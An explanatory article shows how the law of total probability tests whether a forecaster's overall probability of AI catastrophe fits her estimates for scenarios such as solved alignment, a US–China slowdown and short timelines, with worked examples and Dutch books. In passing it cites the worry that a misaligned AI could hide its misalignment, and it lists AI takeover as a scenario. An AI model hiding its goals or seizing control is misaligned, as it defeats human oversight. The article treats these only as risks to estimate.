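# Checking an overall probability of AI catastrophe against estimates for particular scenarios

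## What figures does the check compare?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will lead to catastrophe, informally called p(doom). Many also estimate how likely a catastrophe would be under a particular condition, for example if researchers learn in time how to make advanced systems safe, if governments agree to slow development, or if very capable systems arrive within a few years.

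If a person has said how likely each of a complete set of scenarios is, and how likely catastrophe is in each, then only one overall probability of catastrophe is consistent with those figures. This follows from the law of total probability, a theorem of elementary probability. Anyone with the person's figures can calculate that value and compare it with the overall probability the person gave. The comparison takes a minute, but it requires understanding a few terms from probability theory and some phrases from the AI debate whose meanings are less clear than they seem.

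### Credence and conditional probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so a credence of 0.38 is the same as a probability of 38%. Credences apply to one-off questions as well as to coins and dice. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey opens his textbook chapter *Probability* by asking whether there was once life on Mars. He says that someone whose credence is 1/10 thinks one dollar is exactly the right price for a ticket that pays ten dollars if there was life and nothing if there was not. Jeffrey concedes that the ticket's owner may not live to cash it, and a ticket on an AI catastrophe would have this problem to a greater degree, but the ticket is only meant to give the number a meaning. The overall probability of AI catastrophe is a credence that takes every scenario into account.

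A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conditional Probability* (2010), a course text, has the example of rain in the afternoon given a cloudy morning. Take instead a commuter who knows her line well. It rains on 30 mornings in 100, and on 15 of those 30 her train is late. Her probability of a late train given rain is 15 out of 30, or 50%. In general, for an outcome C and a condition S to which the person gives some chance:

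P(C | S) = P(C and S) / P(S)

The left side reads "the probability of C given S". The right side is the share of cases with S that also contain C. People often confuse this probability with two others. One is the probability that both events happen. The probability of rain *and* a late train is 15%, the share of all mornings that have both, while the probability of a late train *given* rain is 50%, the share of wet mornings that have a late train. The other is the probability of rain given a late train, which also depends on how often trains are late in dry weather.

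Jeffrey also explains conditional probability as a price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and the train is late, and nothing if it rains and the train is on time. If it doesn't rain, the seller refunds the price. The price a person thinks fair is her conditional probability of a late train given rain, so the commuter would pay 50 cents.

The ratio above follows from such prices. The commuter could buy two ordinary tickets instead. One pays $1 if it rains and the train is late, and is worth 15 cents to her. The other pays 50 cents if the day stays dry, and is worth 70% of 50 cents, or 35 cents. Together they always pay the same as the conditional ticket, counting its refund, so they should cost the same, and they do (15 + 35 = 50 cents). If x is the price of the conditional ticket, the same reasoning gives x = P(C and S) + x × P(not-S), which rearranges into the ratio.

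Most authors treat the ratio as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* cautions that this is a technical usage and may not match the notion people had before they learned the formula. This matters for AI estimates because a speaker who says "if we slowed down" may mean something other than the ratio.

### Scenarios, weights and the law

A partition is a list of scenarios of which exactly one must be true. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, a survey of the philosophical literature, adds that the person must already be sure that exactly one is true, though she may not know which. "Rain" and "no rain" form a partition of tomorrow's weather, provided it is settled whether drizzle counts as rain. A person's credence in a scenario is its scenario weight, and the weights in a partition add up to 100%.

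With two scenarios, S and not-S, the law of total probability takes two lines to derive:

P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not-S)

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not-S) × P(C | not-S)

The first line holds because C, if it happens, happens either with S or without it, never both. The second line rewrites each term using the ratio definition: since P(C | S) is P(C and S) divided by P(S), P(C and S) is P(S) multiplied by P(C | S). Each additional scenario adds one term of the same form. If the person gives a scenario zero probability, the ratio is 0/0, but the scenario's weight is zero, so its term drops out.

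Suppose the commuter's train is late on 7 of the 70 dry mornings, or 10%. Her overall probability of a late train is then 30% × 50% + 70% × 10% = 15% + 7% = 22%, which matches the count of 22 late trains in 100 mornings. A textbook section on the *Law of total probability* describes the result as an average of the conditional probabilities for each case, weighted by how likely each case is. The 22% is closer to the dry-weather 10% than to the wet-weather 50% because most mornings are dry.

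The law also applies to single cases, where there is no series of mornings to count. In a later part of *Probability*, Jeffrey describes a pathologist examining tissue from a tumour. She is sure that exactly one of three diagnoses is right, and gives them probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The patient's chance of surviving five years is 0.4 on the first diagnosis, 0.6 on the second and 0.9 on the third. The pathologist's overall probability of survival has to be 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 1/2, or about 0.68. This figure depends on the three diagnoses in the same way that p(doom) depends on scenarios for AI.

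### What the scenarios usually mean

"Catastrophe" in these estimates usually means human extinction or an outcome about as bad and as permanent, such as people losing control of their future to AI systems, though authors differ on which outcomes count.

"Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems that want what people want them to want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, describes it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, as how to make a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values. Solving it "in time" means solving it before systems exist whose failure nobody could undo. Kokotajlo also says that a misaligned system might notice its misalignment and hide it until hiding no longer matters. The scenario therefore has to be that researchers really have solved alignment. Someone who shares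 Kokotajlo's worry should give a higher conditional probability of catastrophe to the scenario in which developers believe they have solved it.

A "coordinated slowdown" is an agreement between governments, in most versions led by the United States and China, to develop AI more slowly than they would under competition. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend one such agreement, called Plan A. In their scenario, action by the two governments delays the arrival of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report on the plan, describes it as a call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance slowly and safely instead of racing in secret. Even with this slowdown, Kokotajlo expects that the economy might still double every year. A pause by a single company, or by the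 United States alone, would be a different scenario.

"Short timelines" are expectations that AI will reach some level of ability within a few years. The phrase needs a specific milestone and a cut-off date before it can serve as a scenario. Kokotajlo's milestone is the full automation of AI research and development, and his median date for it is the end of 2028. This means he thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then, so "by the end of 2028" gets a scenario weight of about one half and "later or never" gets the other half.

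These three scenarios do not form a partition. Plan A is largely meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, so a slowdown and a solution could easily both happen, and it is also possible that none of the three happens. The simplest remedy is to pair each scenario with the case where it does not happen, and to check the overall probability against one pair at a time.

### An invented forecaster

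In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a forecaster puts the overall probability of AI catastrophe at 38%. She gives a 40% chance that researchers solve alignment in time. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% if they do and 60% if they don't, using the same definition of catastrophe for all her estimates.

| Scenario | Scenario weight | Probability of catastrophe given the scenario | Weight × conditional probability |
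|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers solve alignment in time | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| They do not | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% |

The last column adds up to her overall figure, so her figures agree. The two 60% figures in one row match only by coincidence. The first is her credence that alignment goes unsolved, and the second is her credence in catastrophe given that it does. On her figures, out of 100 equally likely futures, researchers solve alignment in 40, and 2 of those 40 end in catastrophe anyway. They fail in the other 60, and 36 of those end in catastrophe.

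Neither of her conditional figures is extreme, and both can be defended. Solving alignment does not bring the risk to zero, because people can do terrible things with AI that obeys them. Kokotajlo's list of dangers includes misuse, a third world war and the concentration of power in a few hands, as well as the loss of control over AI. Failing to solve alignment does not make catastrophe certain either, because governments might keep AI development below the dangerous level until the problem is solved, which Plan A expressly allows.

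Real forecasters seldom supply the whole table. Plan A puts the probability of its plan, or something like it, happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. That row is therefore nearly complete, and multiplying the two figures gives a contribution of 0.75 to 3 percentage points to the overall figure. The rest depends on the scenarios that make up the remaining 80–95% of the probability. In the interview, Kokotajlo says he thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present racing conditions, which is informative but not a number one can multiply.

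### Why anyone runs the check

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare their forecasts with what happens. If a weather service announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. Nobody can check p(doom) this way because, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes, there is little empirical evidence to base such assessments on and no history of repeated events. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) reports a study in which a "skeptics" group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high.

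The law of total probability uses only the person's own figures, not data on catastrophes, and it applies equally to skeptics and to people who are worried. Jeffrey makes a similar point about Mars. He has no exact probability for life there, or for intelligent life, but he knows that whatever numbers anyone finds acceptable, the one for life cannot be lower than the one for intelligent life. Credences that together obey the probability rules are called coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* attributes the term to Bruno de Finetti, who defined it through betting, so that incoherent credences leave a person open to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

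Lohn himself doubts that probability is the right tool for this subject, because experts face mostly ignorance and only a little randomness. He gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces that nobody has seen. He would let an analyst report a "Belief" of 1/6 in a star, for the one face known to have it, and a Belief of 2/6 in no star, for the two known blanks. The remaining half is ignorance. The law can't test Beliefs like these, because its derivation starts by adding probabilities across cases, and Beliefs do not add up to 1 here and are not meant to. It can test an ordinary p(doom) and the conditional figures people give with it, because those are plain probabilities.

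## Where must the overall probability lie, and which mistakes does that expose?

Unlike the invented forecaster, most people leave out some of the figures that the law of total probability uses. They may say how likely a catastrophe is in each of two scenarios without saying how likely the scenarios are, or describe only one scenario. The law still limits the overall probability, though less tightly.

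### The range test

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 60% if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) arrives before 2030, and at 30% otherwise. She doesn't say how likely AGI is before 2030, but her overall probability still can't be 25%. If she were certain that AGI would not arrive before 2030, it would be 30%, and any chance she gives to early AGI raises it.

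The same holds for any partition. Let the scenarios have weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and conditional probabilities of catastrophe r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, and let U be the highest of the conditional probabilities. Then

P(C) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ ≤ w₁U + w₂U + … + wₙU = U

The inequality holds because no r exceeds U and no weight is negative, and the last step holds because the weights add up to 1. If L is the lowest of the conditional probabilities, the same argument with L in place of U shows that P(C) cannot be below L. The overall probability can equal U only if all the weight is on scenarios whose risk is U. So if someone gives some chance to both early and late AGI, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% for early and 30% for late, their overall probability must be strictly between 30% and 60%.

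The range test checks whether the overall probability lies between the lowest and highest conditional probabilities in a partition. You can apply it without knowing the weights, because the bounds hold whatever the weights are.

Jaynes (1994), in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, a draft textbook chapter, calls this a very elementary theorem. De Finetti named the property "conglomerability", and Jaynes remarks that it may seem "too trivial to deserve a name". *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) puts it in terms of learning. If a person's probability would end up between two values whichever scenario she learned to be true, it should already be between them. The person with the 25% expects to find out by 2030 whether AGI has come. If she learned only that, she would move to 60% or to 30%. Either answer would make her more worried, and if she already knows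 that, she should be more worried now.

Mathematicians disagree about whether the property holds for infinite partitions. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) explains that it holds trivially for finite ones, but that de Finetti discovered in 1930 that it can fail for infinite ones. A common example has two whole numbers, i and j, with no upper limit on either and every pair equally likely. Whatever i is, only finitely many values of j are less than or equal to it, so i seems certain to be smaller than j. The same reasoning starting from j makes this seem impossible. Jaynes thinks the puzzle comes from doing arithmetic directly on an infinite set, when one should do it on a finite set first and then let the set grow. On a grid of 100 by 100 numbers, the probability that i is smaller than j is 49.5%. The conditional probabilities for the separate values of i run from 0 to 99%, so the overall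 figure is inside the range, and it stays inside as the grid grows. The dispute doesn't affect AI forecasts, because lists of AI scenarios are finite, and a forecaster can make an endless list of arrival years finite by grouping together all years after 2050.

Passing the range test means little if the range is wide. The invented forecaster's alignment figures, 5% and 60%, would allow any overall probability between them, a range that covers more than half the scale from 0% to 100%.

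### The implied weight

The weighted-average test is stricter. It asks whether the overall probability equals the weighted average of the conditional probabilities, and it needs the scenario weights. If a person has given two conditional probabilities and an overall one but no weights, the equation can be solved for the missing weight. Write w for the weight of a scenario S:

overall = w × (risk with S) + (1 − w) × (risk without S)

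overall − risk without S = w × (risk with S − risk without S)

w = (overall − risk without S) / (risk with S − risk without S)

This fraction is the implied weight. Its denominator is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, and its numerator is the difference between the overall probability and the conditional probability without S.

Suppose the invented forecaster, like the person above, puts the risk at 60% if AGI comes before 2030 and at 30% otherwise. Her overall probability is 38%, which is between those two figures, so she passes the range test. It implies a weight on early AGI of (38 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 8/30, or about 27%. But she puts the probability of AGI before 2030 at 50%. With that weight, her overall probability should be 50% × 60% + 50% × 30% = 45%. She fails the weighted-average test by 7 percentage points, although each of her figures looks reasonable.

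She can use the law to work out what each of the four numbers would have to be if the other three were right, but not which one is wrong. The weight on early AGI would have to be 27%, the overall probability 45%, the risk with early AGI 46%, or the risk with late AGI 16% (since 50% × 60% + 50% × 16% = 38%). She may find some of these much easier to accept than others.

The range test is a special case of this calculation. For the person with an overall probability of 25%, the implied weight is (25 − 30) / 30, or about −17%. For an overall probability of 65%, the implied weight would be about 117%. A credence can't be negative or above 100%, and the formula gives such a value exactly when the overall probability is outside the range.

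The implied weight is unreliable when the two conditional probabilities are close together. If a person puts the risk at 40% with some scenario and 36% without it, an overall probability of 38% implies a weight of 50%, and an overall probability of 39% implies 75%. Rounding alone could change the overall probability by that one point. If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the scenario makes no difference to the risk, and the overall probability must equal them both. The denominator of the fraction is then zero, so there is no implied weight.

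With three or more scenarios, the overall probability no longer determines the weights. Suppose a person puts the risk at 60%, 30% and 5% in three scenarios and at 30% overall. He might be certain that the second scenario will happen, or he might rule it out and give about 45% to the first and 55% to the third. He has to supply all but two of the weights before anyone can work out the other two.

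### One total for every partition

The invented forecaster also gives a coordinated slowdown a 20% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 45% if it doesn't. Her overall probability would then be 20% × 10% + 80% × 45% = 2% + 36% = 38%. Her alignment figures also gave 38%, but her timeline figures give 45%.

Every partition has to return the same total, because a partition is only a way of sorting the same possible futures. Take 100 equally likely futures, as before. Sorted by whether governments agree to slow down, 20 of them have a slowdown and 2 of these end in catastrophe, while 36 of the other 80 do. This makes 38 catastrophes. Sorted by when AGI arrives, 30 of the 50 early futures and 15 of the 50 late ones end in catastrophe, which makes 45. Sorting the futures differently cannot add seven catastrophes. If the forecaster tried to sort them both ways at once,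 she would have to fill in this table:

| Catastrophes among 100 futures | AGI before 2030 | AGI later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | ? | ? | 2 |
| No coordinated slowdown | ? | ? | 36 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 38 or 45 |

No numbers can fill the four missing entries, because they would have to add up to 38 by rows and to 45 by columns. Anyone can discover this inconsistency from their own conditional probabilities and weights, even if they have never stated an overall probability.

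She also can't fix the timeline figures just by raising her overall probability to 45%, because that would conflict with two other partitions. The slowdown figures would then have an implied weight of (45 − 45) / (10 − 45) = 0, so she would have to regard a slowdown as impossible. Her alignment figures would imply a 27% chance that researchers solve alignment in time, but she has said 40%.

Jaynes discusses a puzzle in which two partitions give answers that are much further apart. Someone repeatedly throws a four-sided die whose faces show two kinds of particle and their antiparticles. Whenever a particle and its antiparticle come up in succession, both vanish from the record. The question is how likely the last throw was to make a pair vanish. Given the record just before the last throw, the probability is at most 1/4, because only one face can cancel the last one on the record. In the 1986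 paper Jaynes is criticising, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld argued that the probability is at least 3/4 given the record after the last throw. Since both sets of records are partitions, the overall probability would have to be both at most 1/4 and at least 3/4.

According to Jaynes, the two sets of conditional probabilities rest on different background assumptions. One set is calculated as if all sequences of throws were equally likely, and the other as if all earlier *records* were equally likely. These assumptions differ because some records can arise from vastly more sequences than others. The two sets therefore answer different problems, which the notation did not show.

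Something similar may have happened to the forecaster. Her timeline figures average to 45%, which is exactly her figure for a world *without* a slowdown. When she thought about early and late AGI, she may have been picturing companies and countries racing as they do now, and may have left out the 20% chance that they stop. In that case her figures fit together after all, because the law also holds inside a scenario. The 45% risk without a slowdown is itself a weighted average of the risk without a slowdown when AGI is early and the risk without a slowdown when AGI is late. Her full partition then has three scenarios:

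| Scenario | Scenario weight | Risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| No slowdown, AGI before 2030 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| No slowdown, AGI later or never | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% |

Dividing a scenario like this never changes the overall probability, but it can widen the range in which that probability must lie. The slowdown figures alone gave a range of 10% to 45%. Splitting "no slowdown" in two widens it to 10% to 60%. So for someone who doesn't know how likely each scenario is, a few broad scenarios give a stricter range test than many narrow ones.

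Partitions can also conflict when nobody has stated any weights. The overall probability must pass the range test on every partition, so it must lie where all the ranges overlap. Manski (2026), an economist at Northwestern University, gives a medical example of this in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Data on three clinicians' patients show that the probability of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 for one clinician's patients, between 0.2 and 0.6 for another's, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest of the three intervals, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result.

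Manski has to assume that the three groups share one survival probability, and he warns that the result may mislead if they don't. A forecaster has only one overall probability, so she doesn't need this assumption, provided that her conditional probabilities all refer to the same catastrophe and the same background. If the invented forecaster meant her timeline figures literally, her three ranges are 5–60% for alignment, 10–45% for a slowdown and 30–60% for timelines. All three overlap only between 30% and 45%. The timeline figures set the lower limit and the slowdown figures set the upper one, while the alignment figures have no effect. If her slowdown figures had been 10% and 25%, no overall probability would have fallen within all three ranges.

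### Incomplete lists

The range test applies only when the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping, but people who discuss AI scenarios often describe only the ones that interest them.

Suppose a forecaster describes two scenarios. In one, to which he gives a weight of 30%, a single company reaches AGI well ahead of its competitors, and he puts the risk at 20%. In the other, with a weight of 40%, several companies reach it at nearly the same time, and he puts the risk at 50%. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a government project and a future in which nobody builds AGI. He has given no risk for it. If x stands for that risk, then

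overall = 30% × 20% + 40% × 50% + 30% × x = 26% + 30% × x

The risk x can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall probability can be anything from 26% to 56%.

An overall probability of 55% is therefore possible, even though it exceeds both conditional probabilities he gave. Someone who treated 20% and 50% as the whole list when applying the range test would wrongly accuse him of a contradiction. An overall probability of 60% is impossible, because the scenarios he left out would need a risk of (60 − 26) / 30, or 113%. An overall probability of 22% is also impossible, even though it lies between 20% and 50%, because his two scenarios already contribute 26%.

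He may still reject an overall probability that is mathematically possible. For the total to reach 55%, the scenarios he left out would need a risk of about 97%, which he probably does not believe if they are mostly futures without AGI.

Manski derives the same kind of interval for surveys that some people do not answer. Such a survey shows how common an outcome is among those who answered and what share of people did not answer, but not how common the outcome is among the rest. The law of total probability then gives an interval for the whole population that is as wide as the share of people who did not answer. Likewise, the interval here is 30 points wide because the forecaster gave no risk for scenarios with a combined probability of 30%.

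Researchers often avoid such an interval by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. For the forecaster, this would mean that the scenarios he left out are on average as dangerous as the ones he described, which would make his overall probability 26/70, or about 37%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible in observational data. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The assumption looks especially doubtful for AI scenarios. People usually describe a scenario because it seems dangerous or hopeful, so there's no reason to expect the ones they leave out to be equally dangerous on average.

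He can still narrow the interval without knowing x exactly. If he is confident that the risk in the remaining scenarios is at most 10%, his overall probability must be between 26% and 29%.

An incomplete list may also explain the person whose overall probability was 25%. Her "otherwise" covered every future in which AGI does not arrive before 2030, but she may have meant the 30% risk to apply only if AGI arrives after 2030. In that case, she left out the possibility that it never arrives. If she gave a 25% chance to early AGI, 33% to later AGI and 42% to no AGI, with no risk in the last case, her overall probability would be about 25%. This would remove the violation, but only if she believes there is a sizeable chance that AGI never arrives.

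An estimate can also be incomplete because it covers only one route to an existential outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the probability of an existential outcome into two parts: the probability that a specified AI-caused disaster on the scale of civilisation occurs and leads to an existential outcome, and the probability of an existential outcome without that disaster, for example because people gradually and permanently lose power to AI systems. Suppose a person gives the disaster a 20% chance of occurring, and a 25% chance of leading to an existential outcome if it does. The first part is then 5%. Her overall probability could be anywhere from 5% to 85%, because she hasn't estimated the chance of an existential outcome in the 80% of futures where the disaster doesn't occur.

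### Survival stories and destruction stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list the ways in which humanity might survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity (a technical plateau), or people might stop its development (a cultural plateau). If very powerful systems do arrive, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). One then estimates the probability that each of these fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four probabilities. If each is 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

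This is the law of total probability applied to an unusual partition. The five scenarios are survival by each of the four routes and the failure of all four. The conditional probability of catastrophe is 0 in each of the first four and 1 in the last, so the overall probability is the probability that all four routes fail. That is correct only if the list of routes is complete.

In his commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a future with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them have goals that conflict with human ones, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and his co-authors count this as a case of oversight. Dung considers it at least an atypical case, because people might have no control over any of the systems. An estimator who overlooks this future when judging how likely oversight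 is to fail will overestimate the probability of catastrophe.

The more traditional method is to describe ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and estimate how likely each is. Missing one of these makes the estimate too low. Dung therefore proposes treating the survival-story estimate as an upper bound and the destruction-story estimate as a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is flawed. For example, someone who gets 6.25% from the four survival stories might also think that there is a 7% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI and a further 3% chance that people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. If those two cases do not overlap, the probability must be at least 10%, which is above the 6.25% upper bound. The estimates conflict even if both lists are incomplete.

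Adding an item for "every other way in which humanity survives" makes any list of scenarios logically complete. Dung objects that nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario defined only as different from everything they have thought of. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it also applies to many ordinary conditional probabilities, since "no slowdown" covers many futures that the forecaster hasn't pictured. Coherence can still be checked. If the forecaster gives a number for the catch-all scenario, the weighted-average test uses it, however poor it is. If she declines to give one, the overall probability can lie anywhere within an interval.

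### Ceilings and floors

The shortest incomplete list has one scenario in it. Suppose a person gives a scenario some weight and a conditional probability of catastrophe, and says nothing about the alternative. The risk without the scenario may be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible overall probability and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

floor = weight × risk

ceiling = weight × risk + (1 − weight) = 1 − weight × (1 − risk)

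The last expression subtracts weight × (1 − risk), which is the probability that the scenario occurs and no catastrophe follows. The person has already assigned that probability to a safe outcome, so it can't count toward catastrophe.

The invented forecaster gives a slowdown a 20% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens. Her probability of a slowdown without a catastrophe is 20% × 90% = 18%, so her overall probability of catastrophe can't exceed 82%, however dangerous she thinks a world without a slowdown would be. Anyone who accepts these two figures and also says that catastrophe is 95% likely is contradicting themselves. To keep both the 95% and the 10%, they would have to lower the chance of a slowdown to about 5.6% or less. This is often the quickest way to check a very high p(doom), because it requires only one reasonably likely scenario in which things would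 probably go well.

The floor likewise exposes overall figures that are too low. A person who gives a 50% chance to AGI before 2030, and a 60% chance to catastrophe if that happens, must have an overall probability of at least 30%. If she says 5%, she either thinks early AGI is much less likely than she claimed (at most 8.3%) or does not really believe the 60%.

Logicians know these limits as a probabilistic version of *modus ponens*, the rule that allows one to conclude C from "A" and "if A then C". In *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens*, Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017) replace the two premises with probabilities. If A has probability x, and C has probability y given A, then the probability of C is between xy and xy + 1 − x. (Their introduction misprints the last term as 1 − y.) Both limits equal y when x is 1, but they are 0 and 1 when x is 0, so the conditional premise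 then places no constraint on the probability of C. The gap between the limits is always 1 − x, so the more likely a person thinks the scenario is, the more closely her conditional estimate constrains her overall probability.

If two scenarios cannot both happen, their safe shares add up. The forecaster with the 30% and 40% scenarios has safe shares of 30% × 80% = 24% and 40% × 50% = 20%, so his ceiling is 100% − 24% − 20% = 56%. If the scenarios can overlap, adding the shares can count some safe futures twice. The invented forecaster's safe shares are 18% for a slowdown and 40% × 95% = 38% for solved alignment, and all of the 18% could be inside the 38%. From these figures alone, her ceiling is 62%, the lower of the two separate ceilings, not the 44% that subtracting both shares would give.

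### The likeliest scenario's figure

A person who is fairly sure which scenario is coming may answer the overall question as though that scenario were certain. The invented forecaster gives an 80% chance to a world without a slowdown and puts the risk in that world at 45%. If she gave 45% as her overall probability, she would be ignoring the 20% chance of a slowdown, and her figure would be 7 points too high.

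The range test doesn't catch this mistake, because the figure is at the edge of the range, not beyond it. Calculating the implied weight does catch it, because an overall probability of 45% implies that a slowdown has no chance, and she has said 20%. An overall probability identical to one of someone's conditional ones is worth questioning, since they may not have meant to rule out the other scenarios.

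Mistaking the risk in the likeliest scenario for the overall risk matters most when that scenario is safe and an unlikely one is very dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI progress will soon level off, with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a 10% chance that it won't, with a 50% risk if it doesn't. His overall probability must be 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%. If he reports only the 1% risk for the scenario he expects, he understates his own estimate by a factor of almost six. He can reasonably describe the future he expects, but the 1% is conditional on AI progress levelling off.

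### When a weight changes

Suppose the United States and China begin serious negotiations, and the invented forecaster raises her probability of a coordinated slowdown from 20% to 50%. If she still puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with a slowdown and 45% without one, her overall probability must fall from 38% to 27.5% (50% × 10% + 50% × 45%).

The size of the change follows directly from the law:

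change in overall = change in weight × (risk with S − risk without S)

Here the overall probability changes by 30% × (10% − 45%) = −10.5 percentage points. A reader can check the direction of the change without any numbers. Someone who thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk, and who now thinks a slowdown is more likely, should be less worried than before if nothing else has changed. If the two conditional probabilities were equal, the overall probability would not change, because a slowdown would make no difference to the risk.

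If she leaves her overall probability at 38%, she may have forgotten to update it, or the news may have changed her conditional probabilities as well. Perhaps governments are negotiating because an AI system caused a serious accident, which convinced her that these systems are more dangerous than she thought. If she now puts the risk without a slowdown at 66%, for example, an overall probability of 38% is right, since 50% × 10% + 50% × 66% = 38%. An unchanged overall probability is therefore a mistake only if her conditional probabilities are unchanged too, and one has to ask her for both conditional probabilities again to find out.

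Changing a weight in one partition also affects the others. Her overall probability is now 27.5%, which is lower than both of her timeline figures, 60% and 30%. If she meant those figures to cover all futures, with or without a slowdown, at least one of them has to come down. The risk given late AGI is an average over futures with and without a slowdown, so it should usually fall when slowdowns become more likely. Her alignment figures, 5% and 60%, can stay the same only if she raises her probability that researchers solve alignment in time from 40% to 59%. She may accept that if she thinks a slowdown would give them the years they need.

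### Table of violations

The table lists the mistakes with the figures from the examples. "Risks" are conditional probabilities of catastrophe, in the same order as the scenarios.

| Violation | Example | What the other figures require |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability outside the range | AGI before 2030 or not: risks 60% and 30%; overall 25% | Overall between 30% and 60% |
| Wrong implied weight | Same risks; overall 38%; stated weight on early AGI 50% | Weight of 27%, or overall 45% |
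| Impossible remainder | Two scenarios with weights 30% and 40%, risks 20% and 50%; overall 60% | Overall between 26% and 56% |
| Disagreeing partitions | Slowdown figures total 38%; timeline figures total 45% | The same total from both |
| Likeliest scenario's figure given as the overall one | Slowdown or not: weights 20% and 80%, risks 10% and 45%; overall 45% | Overall 38% |
| Overall figure left unchanged after a weight moved | Weight on slowdown rises from 20% to 50%, risks stay at 10% and 45%; overall stays at 38% | Overall 27.5% |

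## What is wrong with figures that fail, and how large a miss counts?

A person whose figures fail the range test or the weighted-average test may ask why that matters, since nobody can show that her overall probability is wrong. De Finetti gave two reasons. Her figures commit her to bets that together lose money whatever happens, and a different set of figures is certain to be more accurate.

### Bets that lose in every case

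Take the person who puts the risk at 60% if AGI arrives before 2030 and at 30% otherwise, but gives an overall probability of 25%. Suppose she treats each figure as a fair price, at which she would either buy or sell a ticket. A bookmaker proposes three trades:

- She sells, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe.
- She buys, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe. She gets her money back if AGI does not arrive before 2030.
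- She buys, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe. She gets her money back if AGI does arrive before 2030.

The last two are called-off bets, which Jeffrey uses to explain conditional probability. Exactly one of them stays in force. If AGI comes early, she has paid 60 cents for a ticket on catastrophe and sold an identical one for 25 cents. If it doesn't, she has paid 30 cents for the ticket and still sold the other for 25.

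| Outcome | Ticket she sold | Called-off bet in force | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030, catastrophe | −75 cents | +40 cents | −35 cents |
| AGI before 2030, no catastrophe | +25 cents | −60 cents | −35 cents |
| AGI later or never, catastrophe | −75 cents | +70 cents | −5 cents |
| AGI later or never, no catastrophe | +25 cents | −30 cents | −5 cents |

If her overall probability were too high, the bookmaker would reverse every trade. At 65% she would lose 5 cents if AGI came early and 35 cents if it didn't.

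Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler one, in which a person has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial. She would pay $1.02 for two tickets that together always pay $1. In both cases the bookmaker needs to know the person's figures but nothing about the subject of the bets.

The invented forecaster with an overall probability of 38% passes the range test, so her error is harder to catch. The same three trades at her prices would lose her 22 cents if AGI came early and gain her 8 cents if it didn't. But she has also put the probability of early AGI at 50%, so she should be willing to pay 15 cents for a ticket that pays 30 cents if AGI arrives before 2030. This ticket gains her 15 cents if AGI is early and loses her 15 cents otherwise. With all four trades, she loses 7 cents whether AGI comes early (−22 + 15)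 or not (8 − 15).

Her loss of 7 cents matches the 7 percentage points by which she failed the weighted-average test. If the stake on the scenario equals the difference between the two risks (here 60 − 30 = 30 cents), the loss on each dollar is always the weighted average minus the overall probability.

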